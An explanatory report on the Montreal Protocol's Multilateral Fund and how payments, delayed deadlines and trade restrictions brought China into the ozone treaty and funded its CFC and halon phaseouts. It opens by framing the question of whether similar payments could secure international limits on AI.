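# Multilateral Fund payments, China's phaseouts under the Montreal Protocol, and the case for paying for AI limits

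## The Montreal Protocol, its fund and China's place in them

The Montreal Protocol is a 1987 treaty, now with 198 parties, that commits them to stop making and using ozone-depleting substances (ODS). These chemicals destroy the ozone layer, the region of the upper atmosphere that absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. Developing countries have later deadlines than developed ones. Since 1991 they have also received money from the Multilateral Fund for the Implementation of the Montreal Protocol (the Fund), which developed countries finance. China has received more than any other country. If developed countries could pay China to give up ODS, could they also pay it to accept limits on artificial intelligence?

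AI limits here are internationally agreed restrictions on advanced AI systems. They might cap the computing power used to train a system, ban certain capabilities, or restrict how systems are deployed.

### The chemicals and their deadlines

For decades, chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were the standard fluid in refrigerators and air conditioners. Manufacturers also used them to blow the bubbles in insulating foam, propel aerosol sprays and clean parts. Their stability made them useful, but it also lets them survive long enough to drift into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine. A single chlorine atom can destroy many ozone molecules. Two solvents, carbon tetrachloride and methyl chloroform, also release chlorine, while halons, which were used in fire extinguishers, release bromine, which does similar damage. Because a tonne of one substance can destroy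 more ozone than a tonne of another, the Protocol measures them in ODP tonnes, which are tonnes weighted by ozone-depleting potential relative to CFC-11, a common foam-blowing agent with a value of 1.

Hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs) replaced CFCs in many uses. They contain hydrogen, so most of the molecules break down lower in the atmosphere and less chlorine reaches the ozone layer. Some still does, so HCFCs were a stopgap. Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which came next, contain no chlorine and don't deplete the ozone layer, but they are strong greenhouse gases. The Multilateral Fund's *Pioneering environmental change* puts their global warming potentials, the warming a tonne causes relative to a tonne of carbon dioxide, at 53 to 14,800.

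By 2016 HFC consumption was growing by 10–15% a year, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026), a briefing by the treaty's permanent staff. The Protocol was the main cause, because firms needed replacements for CFCs and HCFCs. The spread of cooling appliances accounted for the rest. Without new controls, annual HFC emissions were projected to rise from 1.45 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent in 2020 to 4.26 billion in 2050. The parties therefore adopted the Kigali Amendment in 2016, which brought HFCs under the ozone treaty even though they do not deplete ozone. China accepted the amendment in 2021, and 175 parties had ratified it by October 2026.

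The Protocol sets one timetable for each substance for developed countries and a later one for developing countries that qualify under Article 5. A developing country qualifies if its annual consumption of the controlled substances, which the treaty defines as production plus imports minus exports, was below 0.3 kilograms per person when the Protocol entered into force for it. According to Yang (2024), *China's enforcement of international environmental agreements*, Article 5 status gives a country a grace period of 10 to 15 years and access to the Fund.

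The HCFC dates in the table come from Yang, the HFC dates from the Ozone Secretariat, and the dates for the older substances from SARDC's *Summary of Montreal Protocol Control Measures*.

| Substance | Main uses | Developed countries | Article 5 countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs | Cooling, foams, aerosols | Ended by end of 1995 | Ended by 2010 |
| Halons | Fire protection | Ended by end of 1993 | Ended by 2010 |
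| Carbon tetrachloride | Solvent, chemical processing | Ended by end of 1995 | Ended by 2010 |
| Methyl chloroform | Solvent cleaning | Ended by end of 1995 | Ended by 2015 |
| HCFCs | Cooling, foams | Ended by 2020 | End by 2030 |
| HFCs | Cooling, foams | Cut of 85% by 2036 | Cut of 80% by 2045 or 85% by 2047, depending on the group |

Small exemptions apply, including an allowance of HCFCs for servicing existing equipment. The SARDC table shows an older HCFC schedule, under which developing countries would have frozen their consumption in 2016 and ended it in 2040. The parties later moved the end date to 2030. So a country that joined early accepted a set of obligations that the parties could later tighten.

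### Who pays, who votes and who carries out the projects

The Fund pays what the treaty calls incremental cost, which is the extra cost of giving up a controlled substance, beyond what the firm would have spent anyway. For a factory that uses the chemical, this mostly means new equipment and more expensive materials. For a plant that makes the chemical, the Fund's rules for HFCs cover lost profit when the plant closes, compensation for displaced workers, the dismantling of the facility, and the cost of patents, designs and royalties for substitutes (Multilateral Fund, 2025). An enterprise that took the Fund's money to replace CFCs with HFCs may apply again to replace the HFCs, on the same terms as one that has never had a grant.

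Developed countries finance the fund with grants, and each may spend up to 20% of its share on eligible projects that it runs bilaterally with a developing country. The United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) acts as treasurer, and a small secretariat in Montreal does the daily work.

The Executive Committee decides on projects and meets twice a year. The Meeting of the Parties elects its fourteen members annually, seven from developed countries and seven from Article 5 countries, and the chair alternates between the two groups. The Committee's terms of reference require consensus whenever possible. Failing that, a decision needs two-thirds of the members present and voting and a majority within each group. With all fourteen voting, that means ten votes in favour, at least four from each group. Four members of either group can therefore block a decision, such as a grant that donors think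 wasteful or a condition that recipients think unfair. The Ozone Secretariat's *Executive Committee* states that the rule is meant to keep either group from dominating the Fund.

China has sat on the Committee, for example in 2014 and 2025. It had no seat in December 2024, when the Committee noted a verification report on China's HCFC production and approved a further tranche (one instalment of an agreed grant) for China's plan to end that production. By May 2025 China was a member, and the Committee was discussing emissions of HFC-23, a by-product gas, in connection with the same plan. A recipient can therefore sit on the Committee while it reviews that recipient's own plan, but cannot win a vote there without support from donors.

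The money reaches countries mainly through four implementing agencies: the World Bank, UNEP and two other United Nations bodies, the Industrial Development Organization (UNIDO) and the Development Programme (UNDP). They prepare projects with governments, supervise the work and report back. The Committee approved $153.4 million across its meetings of December 2024 and May 2025, with $46.8 million through UNIDO, $39.9 million through UNEP, $32.3 million through the World Bank, $29.5 million through UNDP and $4.9 million through bilateral projects. About 11% of the total covered the agencies' support costs.

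### Thirty-five years of budgets

Every three years the parties negotiate a new budget, called a replenishment, after the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel estimates what developing countries will need to comply. The Multilateral Fund lists budgets of $160 million for 1991–1993 and $510 million for 1994–1996. For almost three decades after that, the budgets stayed between $450 million and $573 million, before adjusting for inflation. The budget then rose to $965 million for 2024–2026, when many developing countries had their first HFC limits to meet.

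That rise did not last. The Ozone Secretariat reports that in November 2026 the parties agreed on $695 million for 2027–2029, of which only $360 million is new money and $335 million is carried over from earlier periods. The panel had estimated a need of $1.230 billion to $1.692 billion, according to allAfrica's *Kigali Amendment Faces Crucial Test As Countries Negotiate Funding* (2026), so the agreed sum is 41% to 57% of the estimate. The Fund's unspent cash, which the parties discussed, may partly explain the gap. Pressure on public budgets was the other concern going into the talks. The panel's estimate informs the sum, but donors can offer less.

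From 1991 to the end of 2025, developed countries pledged $5.14 billion to the Fund. By then the Executive Committee had approved $4.49 billion of spending, and $3.90 billion had been paid out. The twelve budgets up to 2026 total more than the pledges, about $6.2 billion, probably because a budget can include money left over from the previous one, which a simple sum counts twice. By June 2026 the Committee had approved 10,584 projects in 144 countries, and the agencies and governments had completed 86% of them.

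The Multilateral Fund counts 510,094 ODP tonnes of production and consumption ended with its support since 1991. Approved spending divided by that figure is about $8.80 per ODP kilogram. This average is crude because the spending also covers HFC projects, training and the salaries of national ozone offices, but it shows the order of magnitude. Worldwide, including rich countries' own cuts, the parties have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances.

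The Fund also advertises a cost of seven cents per tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent avoided, a figure that deserves more caution. It is roughly the Fund's spending divided by all the emissions that the Fund estimates developing countries avoided between 1995 and 2021, about 51.1 billion tonnes. This calculation attributes all of those cuts to the grants, but some would have happened anyway because of the treaty's deadlines, national bans, or suppliers in rich countries that had stopped making the old equipment.

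The Committee approved $3.71 billion for the larger consumers of these chemicals, of which China was the largest, and about $350 million for countries that consume very little.

### China before the phaseout

The World Bank (2014) reports that China's consumption of ozone-depleting substances grew by more than 12% a year from 1986 to 1997. At that rate, it more than tripled over the period. By 1997 China produced roughly 95,800 tonnes a year and consumed 87,600, which made it the world's largest producer and consumer.

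China still counted as a low consumer under Article 5. Its 87,600 tonnes, divided among about 1.2 billion people, came to roughly 0.07 kilograms a head, less than a quarter of the threshold. The country with the largest output therefore received the treaty's most lenient timetable and a claim on the Fund. Six of the eleven years of growth came after China joined the Protocol in 1991, and the grace period made that growth lawful.

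This was the central practical problem for the other parties. Developed countries had to phase out CFCs by the end of 1995, at some cost to their own industries, while China, a single developing country, was adding capacity fast enough to cancel a good part of the benefit. China's absence from a phaseout would affect the ozone layer much more than the absence of a country like Samoa or Togo.

The World Bank gives several reasons why ending the trade inside China was hard. The chemicals were used in foams, refrigeration and air conditioning, aerosols, fire protection and solvent cleaning, all of which were growing quickly, and the firms were scattered across the country. Making the chemicals was becoming more profitable, while the substitutes could not compete, either because of safety concerns or because few suppliers sold them. Multinational companies were also putting pressure on local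 firms, and rules and enforcement were inadequate. A grant could help with the cost of substitutes, but China still had to write the rules and close the plants.

### How China carries out the treaty

When China joined, it set up a National Leading Group for the Protection of the Ozone Layer, a type of standing committee that the Chinese government uses for work involving several ministries. The State Environmental Protection Administration headed it, and seventeen ministries and national agencies sent liaisons. The group oversees the national plan for phasing out each controlled substance.

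The main regulator today is the Ministry of Ecology and Environment, the successor to that administration. Its authority comes from the Air Pollution Prevention and Control Law and from a dedicated regulation on ozone-depleting substances. Yang describes its method as "capacity control and quota management", and it works in roughly this order:

- The ministry bans new production capacity for a substance, typically a couple of years before the Protocol's freeze on that substance begins.
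- It sets the total capacity that the country may keep, and divides quotas among the eligible companies that apply. A company needs a quota licence to produce, import or export.
- It sets separate timetables for each industry, and starts with those that already have a workable substitute.
- Companies register what they produce, sell, use, recycle and destroy with the environmental authorities, from the prefecture up to the ministry. Local agencies inspect them, sometimes unannounced.

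Without the early ban on new capacity, a firm could build a plant in the last years before the freeze and then ask for compensation to close it. The Fund's HFC rules also guard against this by excluding capacity built after a cut-off date.

The ministry, the Ministry of Commerce and the customs service jointly run an office that controls imports and exports. Another office manages the projects that the Fund pays for. Grant money for China's HCFC plans passes from the implementing agencies to the environment ministry's Foreign Economic Cooperation Office. In December 2024, the Executive Committee was still working out how that office should manage the transferred funds.

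Because the chemicals go into products that China exports on a large scale, the environment ministry coordinates regularly with the economic planners at the National Development and Reform Commission and with the ministries for industry and commerce. Yang sees this as the approach of a developmental state, which works closely with its industries to steer them through a change of technology while keeping costs down and exports competitive. On this reading, the treaty's deadlines became part of industrial policy, which helps explain why large producers cooperated.

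This closeness also has a weakness. Yang argues that enforcement in China relies more on administrative measures than on public or independent monitoring. Quotas and registers control only the companies that apply, so an unregistered workshop stays outside the system until an inspector, a competitor or an outsider finds it. The illegal CFC-11 production that came to light in 2018 was outside the system in this way.

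## Why China joined in 1991: money, delay and trade restrictions

China did not sign the Montreal Protocol in 1987, even though the treaty already gave developing countries ten extra years to comply and provided for trade bans against countries that stayed out. It joined on 14 June 1991, a year after the parties met in London and agreed to pay developing countries' costs. The money probably persuaded China to join, although the trade bans were also tightening over the same years.

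### What China and India asked for

The 1987 agreement committed developed countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. Developing countries got their delay and a general promise of help with technology. Pfluger (2010) reports in *Why the Montreal Protocol Is Not a Template for Multilateral Environmental Agreements* that China and India both refused to sign unless industrialised countries paid all the incremental costs of the change, arguing that rich countries had caused the damage. Developed countries had less than a quarter of the world's people but consumed 88% of its CFCs, according to figures that Pfluger takes partly from Richard Benedick, the chief US negotiator.

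Both countries had also been investing in the industry. By 1989 China had twelve CFC factories and India had four. A spokesman for China's environment agency conceded that the Chinese, as a fifth of humanity, would suffer most if the ozone layer broke down, but said the drive to modernise was so strong that China would keep producing the chemicals anyway.

China's bargaining power came from its expected growth. In 1990 the existing parties accounted for over 90% of world production and consumption. But projected growth in China, India, Indonesia and Brazil would have doubled CFC production from its 1986 level, even if all four had followed the Protocol's delayed timetable.

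At a 1989 conference in London, China's environment commissioner proposed a global fund financed entirely by industrialised countries. He also wanted them to supply the more expensive substitutes for CFCs free of charge. India also demanded money but worried more about depending on chemicals it could not make itself. It wanted outright technology transfer, which many Western manufacturers resisted because they held the patents.

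Mostafa Tolba, the head of UNEP, tried to meet these demands in a draft he circulated a month before the London meeting of June 1990. UNEP's *Draft Decisions on the Financial Mechanism* (1990) made a developing country's duty to cut its use of the chemicals "subject to" financial assistance and technology transfer, so the duty would arguably have lapsed if donors had failed to deliver. In London, the parties agreed on weaker wording, which says that a developing country's ability to comply "will depend upon" the money and the technology. A country that cannot comply because it has received too little of either may notify the other parties, who then meet to decide what to do. Nobody can start non-compliance proceedings against it before that meeting.

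The London meeting also made the treaty stricter. The parties replaced the 50% cut in CFCs with a complete phaseout by 2000 for developed countries, and added carbon tetrachloride and methyl chloroform to the controlled substances. China's offer in 1990 was therefore better than in 1987, but it required a larger commitment.

### The price of entry in the London record

The parties created an interim fund of $160 million for 1991–1993, which they could raise by up to $80 million "when more countries become Parties to the Protocol", according to UNEP's *Report of the 2nd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1990). Histories of the treaty often report that the increase depended on China and India joining, which would put an explicit price of $80 million on their entry. Neither country's name appears with these sums in the UNEP report, and on that wording any new member would have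 counted. The Los Angeles Times (1990) simply reported a fund of as much as $240 million, with a quarter of it from the United States.

Tolba told the delegates that two of the newly industrialising countries still outside the treaty represented over a third of mankind, and that there could be no meaningful Protocol without full agreement on incentives for such countries. Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, pledged at least $9 million, rising to $15 million if "other major consumers" joined.

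A year later, Tolba made the link to China explicit. In UNEP's *Report of the 3rd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1991), he states that China's ratification meant adjusting the Fund to $200 million. The parties agreed, and UNEP's *Decision III/22* records the increase of $40 million. China's entry thus released half of the reserve. The other half is consistent with an equal price for India, which did not join until 1992. So the usual story is right in substance, although the 1990 text left it unsaid. (The $160 million that the Multilateral Fund lists for those years is the original figure.)

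In London, the Chinese and Indian delegates promised to recommend the amended treaty to their governments. China then spent a year setting up the necessary technical bodies and completing the legal formalities before it deposited its instrument of accession. Pfluger is wrong to say that China signed in June 1990 and India a day later.

The $40 million went into a shared fund and amounted to less than four cents for each of China's 1.1 billion people. It was in effect a first payment on a much more valuable promise. Developed countries had committed to meeting "all agreed incremental costs" of compliance, and the treaty set no limit on the total.

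### How much each inducement was worth

In London, the parties adopted a list of costs eligible for payment that included new equipment, patents, building plants to make substitutes, importing substitutes and retraining workers. The money had to come on top of existing aid, as grants or on concessional terms. The promise covered only "agreed" costs, so the Executive Committee could reject a cost or subtract savings that a firm would make from newer equipment.

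A country considering the offer in 1991 also had to ask whether the donors would pay. By June, UNEP had received $12.7 million of the roughly $53 million due for that year. The Committee had allocated $7.9 million to the agencies, according to UNEP's *Annex IX*, a budget table. India's experience shows that the doubt was reasonable. Sharma (1995), in *The phase continues*, reported that India expected about $2 billion from the Fund and had so far received just over $10 million.

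Delaying a cost makes it easier to bear, because the country can use the money for something else in the meantime. At a discount rate of 5% a year, delaying a $100 cost by ten years cuts its present value to 100/1.05¹⁰, or about $61. Delay also gives foreign firms time to develop substitutes and bring down their price.

In London, the parties also gave developing countries the advantage of a later baseline for measuring their CFC cuts. Developed countries' baseline was their consumption in 1986. A developing country's was its average consumption in 1995–1997 or 0.3 kilograms per person, whichever was lower. China's consumption was far below 0.3 kilograms per person, so every tonne it added before 1997 raised its baseline.

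**Trade restrictions.** Article 4 of the Protocol bans trade with non-parties in stages, first in the chemicals and then in goods that contain them. These were the terms after London:

| Trade with non-parties | CFCs and halons | Substances added in 1990 |
|---|---|---|
| Buying the chemicals from them | Banned from January 1990 | Banned within one year of the new rules taking effect |
| Selling the chemicals to them | Banned from January 1993 | Banned from one year after the new rules take effect |
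| Buying products that contain the chemicals, such as refrigerators | Parties draw up a list by January 1992; ban follows within a year of the list taking effect | List within three years; ban follows within a year of the list taking effect |
| Buying products made with the chemicals but not containing them, such as some electronics | Parties decide by January 1994 whether a ban is feasible | Parties decide within five years |

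Parties also promised to discourage exports of technology for making or using the chemicals. A party that objected to a product list did not have to apply it, so the threatened trade restrictions might not be enforced by every party.

China made its own CFCs, so it could probably have coped with the bans on the chemicals. The ban on products was a bigger threat, because Chinese refrigerator makers earned substantial revenue abroad. China deposited its instrument of accession five days before the parties met in Nairobi to consider the proposed product list. The same meeting was also due to settle the Fund's budget, so the timing may have had nothing to do with the list.

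### When payment is enough and when it needs a threat

The three inducements fit into one inequality. A country gains from joining if

E + P + T ≥ C

where E is the value to that country of the extra environmental protection that results from its joining, P is the payment it expects, T is the trade loss it avoids, and C is its cost of compliance. All four are present values, so later amounts count for less. This is the participation condition, which the report applies later to AI limits.

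E is usually small because it covers only the improvement that China's own membership brings. If other countries stop using CFCs, China benefits whether or not it joins. China is large enough that its membership still has some environmental value, but it would bear the full cost of joining for a benefit shared with every other country.

In an invented example, acting at once would cost a country $1,000 million and bring it environmental benefits worth $150 million. If it acted ten years later, a 5% discount rate would reduce the present value of the cost to $614 million and that of the benefits to $92 million. Staying outside the treaty would cost it $300 million in lost trade, or $600 million if it depended heavily on exports.

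| Terms on offer | Cost (C) | Environmental gain (E) | Avoided trade loss (T) | Smallest payment that brings it in (P) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No delay, no trade ban | 1,000 | 150 | 0 | 850 |
| Ten-year delay, no trade ban | 614 | 92 | 0 | 522 |
| Ten-year delay and trade ban | 614 | 92 | 300 | 222 |
| Same terms, large exporter | 614 | 92 | 600 | 0 |

Payment alone is enough if donors are willing to give the full 522. If the country's membership is worth only 400 to them, there is no deal without a trade ban, because the country needs more than the donors will pay. With the ban, any payment between 222 and 400 leaves both sides better off than if the country stayed out. The large exporter would join because of the ban alone, without any payment.

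Doubt about whether the donors will pay has a similar effect. If they promise to cover the whole cost of 614 but the country sees only a 50% chance that they will, the promise is worth 307. The environmental gain brings the total to 399, which is still less than the cost. The trade ban adds 300, bringing the total to 699 and making it worthwhile to join again.

With a payment of 222, the country joins because staying outside would be worse, but it is still 300 worse off than it would be if there were no trade ban. A poor country could fairly call that coercion. If donors pay the whole cost, the country ends up 92 better off, and the ban only discourages it from holding out for more. The London promise to meet all agreed incremental costs therefore mattered even where a smaller payment and a harsher threat would also have persuaded a country to join.

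### Barrett's account and the case against it

The best-known account of why these elements worked together is in the economist Scott Barrett's *Environment and Statecraft* (2003). He treats protecting the ozone layer as a free-rider problem. Each country would like the others to bear the cost, and no world government can make it contribute. A treaty therefore has to make it in each country's own interest to join.

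Trade restrictions can do that, if other countries believe that the parties will impose them. In Barrett's account, this depends on how many countries have joined. When only a few have, a ban cuts them off from most of the world market and hurts them more than the outsiders. Once most countries have joined, the ban hurts the outsiders more. The parties then also have a reason to apply it, because it stops production from moving to countries without controls. The Protocol helped by taking effect only once at least eleven countries, which together accounted for two-thirds of world consumption in 1986, had joined. By 1990 the parties made up over 90% of the market, so an outsider had few customers left.

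Side payments address a different obstacle, which is that countries valued the ozone layer very differently. Rich countries were willing to spend heavily on it, while poor ones gave priority to growth. Pfluger, drawing on Barrett, argues that payments achieve most when interests differ this sharply, because there is then a large gain to share. The payments also make the threat of trade restrictions easier to defend, since it is hard to justify punishing a poor country for refusing a cost it can't afford.

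James Murdoch and Todd Sandler are more sceptical, arguing in *The Voluntary Provision of a Pure Public Good* (1997) that the early cuts in CFC emissions look like what countries would have chosen without a binding agreement. Many countries had cut further and sooner than the Protocol required, and richer countries, which could better afford the cuts and cared more about the damage, had cut more.

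DeSombre (2000), in *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol*, answers a version of this argument. She accepts that most developed countries moved faster than the treaty required, but doubts they would have done so without it, because the treaty changed what their firms could supply. DuPont, the leading CFC manufacturer, had stopped looking for most substitutes at the start of the 1980s and resumed only in 1986, when international negotiations were under way. That same year, an American industry group foresaw no fully satisfactory alternatives. By 1988 DuPont and AT&T were announcing substitutes at competitive prices for electronics, food packaging and other uses. Firms had invested in research once they expected that customers everywhere would have to buy substitutes.

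DeSombre's evidence weakens the sceptical view for rich countries, but it doesn't show how much they would have done alone. The United States, for example, had begun to restrict CFCs before there was any treaty. For China, the sceptical view explains the first years after 1991 fairly well, because the treaty required no cuts yet and China could join and keep using the chemicals freely. It doesn't explain the end of CFC use by 2010 as well, because the growth in demand and the twelve factories gave no sign that China would have chosen that date by itself.

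### Which inducement moved China

The order of events is the best evidence of why China joined. In 1987 China could have had the delay and already faced the prospect of trade bans, but it stayed out. The parties then added a fund and a firmer commitment on technology, and China's delegate immediately promised to recommend ratification. When China announced its accession in Nairobi, its delegate mentioned the financial support for developing countries but not trade. The omission proves little, because a government would rarely admit that it had yielded to a threat, but the statement fits what China had been demanding since 1989.

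The trade threat had also grown. In 1987 the treaty had few members and its trade restrictions had not yet begun. By June 1991 it had 71 parties, the first ban was in force and the product list had been proposed. The offer of money was new, but refusing to join would also have done more damage to China's trade than in 1987.

Jimin Zhao and Leonard Ortolano studied how China carried out the Protocol and, according to Pfluger, found that industries had different reasons to change. Refrigeration and other exporting sectors wanted to keep their foreign markets and keep up with new technology. Foam makers sold mainly at home, where they faced no pressure from foreign buyers and trade restrictions could not reach them directly, so their motive was the Fund's money. A government that joined only to protect its exporters would still have had to find the money for firms that sold at home.

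China also had domestic and diplomatic reasons to join. The environment agency was weak and short of staff, and running the Fund's projects would bring it money, training and authority over industries that had largely ignored it. Chinese scientists had been pressing the issue since at least 1986, when they persuaded the government to send observers to a UNEP working group. Leading the developing countries in the talks about the Fund also gave China standing it could use in other negotiations.

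India received the same offer as China but accepted it a year later. About two-thirds of its users were small or informal businesses, which the government did not know how to find. Its environment ministry saw the phaseout as costly and unpopular, and its scientists preferred to work on local pollution. Pfluger judges that the promise of money and the threat of lost trade eventually outweighed all this. The delay suggests that these inducements worked faster in China because officials and exporters there already wanted what the treaty offered.

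South Korea, however, shows that an industrialising country could act without a promised grant. It was also still outside the Protocol in June 1991, and its delegate told the Nairobi meeting that sharp cuts in CFC output could cause serious unemployment and social unrest. His government had nevertheless already passed controls, and could only hope for money and technology in return. But Korea was much richer than China, so its example is weak evidence of whether China would have done the same.

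Pfluger concludes that side payments were the dominant factor for both China and India. That seems right for China. Payment was probably necessary in 1991, but it is much less clear that money would have been enough if the rest of the world had kept buying Chinese refrigerators filled with CFCs. The trade restrictions gave exporting industries a reason to support the deal and made it risky for China to wait for a better one. The delay made the payment affordable for donors by postponing most of the work.

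Joining also required less of China than complying would. Nine years after China's accession, DeSombre was still unsure whether large developing countries would give up the chemicals when their deadlines came. She attributed that risk to how the treaty had enticed them to join. China had accepted obligations that were years away in return for money that would start arriving much sooner.

### Why donors paid

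The Montreal Protocol was a very good bargain for the United States. Cass Sunstein's *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007) cites official American estimates that the treaty would bring the country benefits of about $3,575 billion, mostly from avoided skin cancer deaths, at a cost of $21 billion, both in 1985 dollars. Had the United States made the same cuts alone, the estimated benefits would still have been $1,373 billion, at the same cost.

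These estimates run over many decades and depend heavily on the value placed on a life, so the exact figures are unreliable. But the treaty's benefits would still exceed its costs even if the estimate of those benefits were a hundred times too high. The United States stood to gain roughly $2,200 billion from other countries' cuts, which is the difference between the two cases, so it had good reason to pay for some of them.

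The payments were tiny by comparison. The American share of the original fund was $13.3 million a year. The United States paid 25% of the total, so the increase for China added about $10 million to its contribution over three years. UNEP's *Annex X*, the revised scale of contributions, shows that Britain's contribution for the period rose from about $9.2 million to $11.3 million. That was still well below the maximum of $15 million that Thatcher had offered.

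Industry in the donor countries also stood to gain. DeSombre notes that much of the Fund's money buys equipment, chemicals or expertise from firms in developed countries. A grant to a Chinese factory could therefore pay for an order from a Western supplier, which made the Fund easier to defend in donor countries than most foreign aid. Many of the new substitutes sold for five to ten times the price of CFCs, so their makers needed customers who had no cheaper legal choice. American producers expected strict rules at home in any case and wanted their foreign competitors to face the same ones.

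Several developed countries at the London meeting also appealed to fairness, invoking the principle that the polluter pays. That argument alone had not produced a fund in 1987, and the donors were careful to limit how far it committed them. One major contributor accepted the plan on condition that it created no new bureaucracy and set no precedent for other negotiations. The parties wrote a similar reservation into the treaty, under which the financial mechanism is "without prejudice to any future arrangements" on other environmental issues. A year later, in Nairobi, Malaysia's delegate called the Fund precedent-setting and a possible model for the future.

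## How the Fund paid China to end CFC production and use

Because the London promise covered only agreed costs, every payment to China began with a negotiation over what the change would cost. At first the Fund negotiated factory by factory, while China's national output kept rising. From 1997 it paid for reductions across whole industries, and most of the money depended on national totals.

### Estimating the incremental cost

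A grant's size depended on what the firm would have spent anyway. Zhao and Ortolano's *The Chinese Government's Role in Implementing Multilateral Environmental Agreements* describes this baseline as the cost of providing the same service with the old chemical.

Suppose a refrigerator factory needs $900,000 of equipment to make insulating foam without CFCs. It would have spent $250,000 anyway to replace worn-out machines. The substitute adds $80,000 a year to its running costs, and the Fund agrees to cover two years of that added cost. The grant is then $900,000 − $250,000 + $160,000, or $810,000.

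Each of these invented figures is open to dispute. The factory knows its own costs better than the Fund does, and it gains by overstating the price of the new equipment or understating what it would have spent anyway. Zhao and Ortolano found that Chinese ministries had a similar incentive to exaggerate when they reported how much of the chemicals their industries used, because higher use could bring more money.

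This method is harder to apply to a plant that makes CFCs, because a closed plant provides no service to compare with the old one. For these plants, the Fund compensated the owner for shutting down. A subgroup of the Executive Committee met four times between September 1997 and November 1998 to work out guidelines for this compensation, according to UNEP's *Report of the Executive Committee to the Tenth Meeting of the Parties* (1998). China and India, the two countries with the most to claim, held two of the subgroup's six seats.

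### Why grants to single factories did not control output

The World Bank approved three projects for China between 1993 and 1995. The third put many companies under one umbrella grant but still financed each company's conversion separately. The Bank later judged this method slow and expensive, and found that it gave no control over national production or use.

A grant could end the use of CFCs in one refrigerator factory, but the plant that had supplied them could sell to a new foam maker instead. These industries were growing so fast that the plant would have found new customers easily. In 1996, China's production of ozone-depleting substances was 94% above the target in its own national plan, and its consumption was 65% above target. The targets were voluntary, so China had not broken the treaty, but by then it had been receiving money from the Fund for several years.

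Much of the delay came from inexperience. In 1992 and 1993 the project office at China's National Environmental Protection Agency (NEPA) had no standard procedure for applications. Firms did not know how to write a proposal the Fund would accept, and neither the agency nor the industrial ministries could help them much.

NEPA also kept the local environmental bureaus out of the work until 1997, although these bureaus normally enforced its rules. NEPA said this simplified management, but some bureaus suspected it wanted to control the money. Some bureaus learned of a project only when officials invited them to certify the finished work. One of them refused to certify until the factory improved its other environmental controls, which delayed the project by six months.

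Small firms were even harder to reach. More than 1,000 small foam manufacturers received nothing from the Fund, and many did not know that it existed or that they were supposed to stop using CFCs. CFC use in foam kept rising until 1997.

Other countries had similar delays. By November 1998 the Executive Committee had allocated $852 million to projects worldwide, but the agencies had spent only $324 million by the end of 1997. The dates are almost a year apart, which explains some of the gap but probably not most of it.

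Donors also paid late. In December 1994 the Fund was almost $10 million short of what it needed for eligible projects, and China offered to take its money later so that other countries could be paid. By November 1999, donors had paid $858 million of the $983 million they had pledged for 1991–1998, according to UNEP's *Report of the Executive Committee to the Eleventh Meeting of the Parties* (1999). Some observers thought that donors paid more slowly once developing countries had ratified the Protocol. For this view, Zhao and Ortolano cite a 1996 chapter by DeSombre and J. Kauffman, which describes the Fund in its title as a "partial success story". Chinese officials feared that the money would stop if interest in the treaty faded. This was one reason they wanted to phase out the chemicals well before the deadlines.

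### Agreeing on a price for a whole industry

In 1995 the Fund's secretariat introduced the sector plan, an agreement under which the Fund pays a country to phase out a substance across an industry. NEPA was interested at once. It expected a sector plan to cost less per tonne and to make funding more reliable, because the Committee would commit to a total and release part of it each year that China met its target.

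Halons came first because they are especially destructive to ozone. In November 1997 the Committee approved $62 million in principle to end their production and use in China. It would release the money for annual programmes if China kept to the agreed schedule.

The subgroup that had been working on compensation, which included China, also proposed the CFC production agreement, and the Committee adopted it in March 1999. China would receive $150 million over ten years for reducing and then closing its entire CFC production capacity. Since the total was fixed, China would presumably have had to cover any extra costs.

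Some plans were harder to approve. When the Committee met in Beijing in November 1999, a working group had settled the major issues in a plan for solvents but had not agreed on the price. The United States delegate was to draft an agreement, discuss it with other donors and then send it to the Chinese government. The Committee sent plans for tobacco processing and some types of foam back to UNIDO for more work.

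### How China earned each instalment

The World Bank's *Ozone Projects Trust Fund Grant Agreement* (1997), a contract with China, sets out how the payments worked. The Bank held the money in trust for the Fund. Before the grant took effect and China could receive any money, it had to adopt a manual of procedures, have its first annual programme for halons approved, and bring into force a halon production quota system that the Bank found acceptable.

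Every annual programme set a ceiling for the year, the sum available, the policies China would introduce and the work it would do at individual firms. Most of the year's money came in three instalments:

| Share of the year's money | What China had to show |
|---|---|
| First 50% | The Bank and the Committee had approved the programme. National output in the previous year was within its ceiling, or output in the first nine months of that year was no more than 80% of the ceiling. |
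| Next 30% | Output for the whole of the previous year was within its ceiling. Firms had signed contracts for large enough cuts to meet the new target. |
| Last 20% | The Bank had accepted a progress report and an independent audit of the previous year's performance. |

The first programme in an industry was exempt from the tests of the previous year's performance. Money for consultants and training was available as soon as the Bank and the Committee approved a programme.

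Under the programme for 2000, for example, China could draw half of the money early in the year based on its figures for January to September 1999. It needed figures for all of 1999 to draw the next 30%, and the audit of 1999, due by 1 July 2000, to draw the last 20%.

Payments under the contract depended on production, imports and exports for the country as a whole. If one factory closed and another raised its output by the same amount, China had made no progress and could lose its next payment. This was the main improvement on the earlier projects, which let a factory install new equipment and keep its grant whatever happened elsewhere.

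If China missed a target, it would lose funding rather than pay a fine, and the amount depended on when the excess showed up. If output was already too high after nine months and stayed above the ceiling, China could draw none of the three instalments for the following year. If output rose too far only in the last quarter, China might already have drawn the first half, but it could not draw the next 30%. The Bank could also demand repayment of misspent money and cancel the rest of a grant once it had suspended withdrawals for thirty days.

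The regulator, NEPA, also had a financial stake in the targets because it could keep up to 1.5% of each year's money as a management fee, paid in the same three instalments. The fee on the first halon payment of $12.4 million was at most $186,000.

The contract gave China less protection if the donors failed to pay. The Bank had to pay China only if the Executive Committee had supplied the money, so China could meet its ceiling, close the factories and still be left waiting for payment. This was a realistic worry after the shortfall of 1994.

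Later agreements kept the same basic design. Under an HCFC agreement published by UNIDO, China must accept independent verification and meet the conditions for a tranche at least eight weeks before the Committee considers it.

Tying payment to national totals also changed the incentive to misreport. A government gained by exaggerating its industry's use of a chemical when it applied for a grant, but once the baseline was fixed, reporting lower totals worked in its favor while it waited for a tranche. Independent audits were a sensible safeguard against underreporting, at least for licensed plants with production records.

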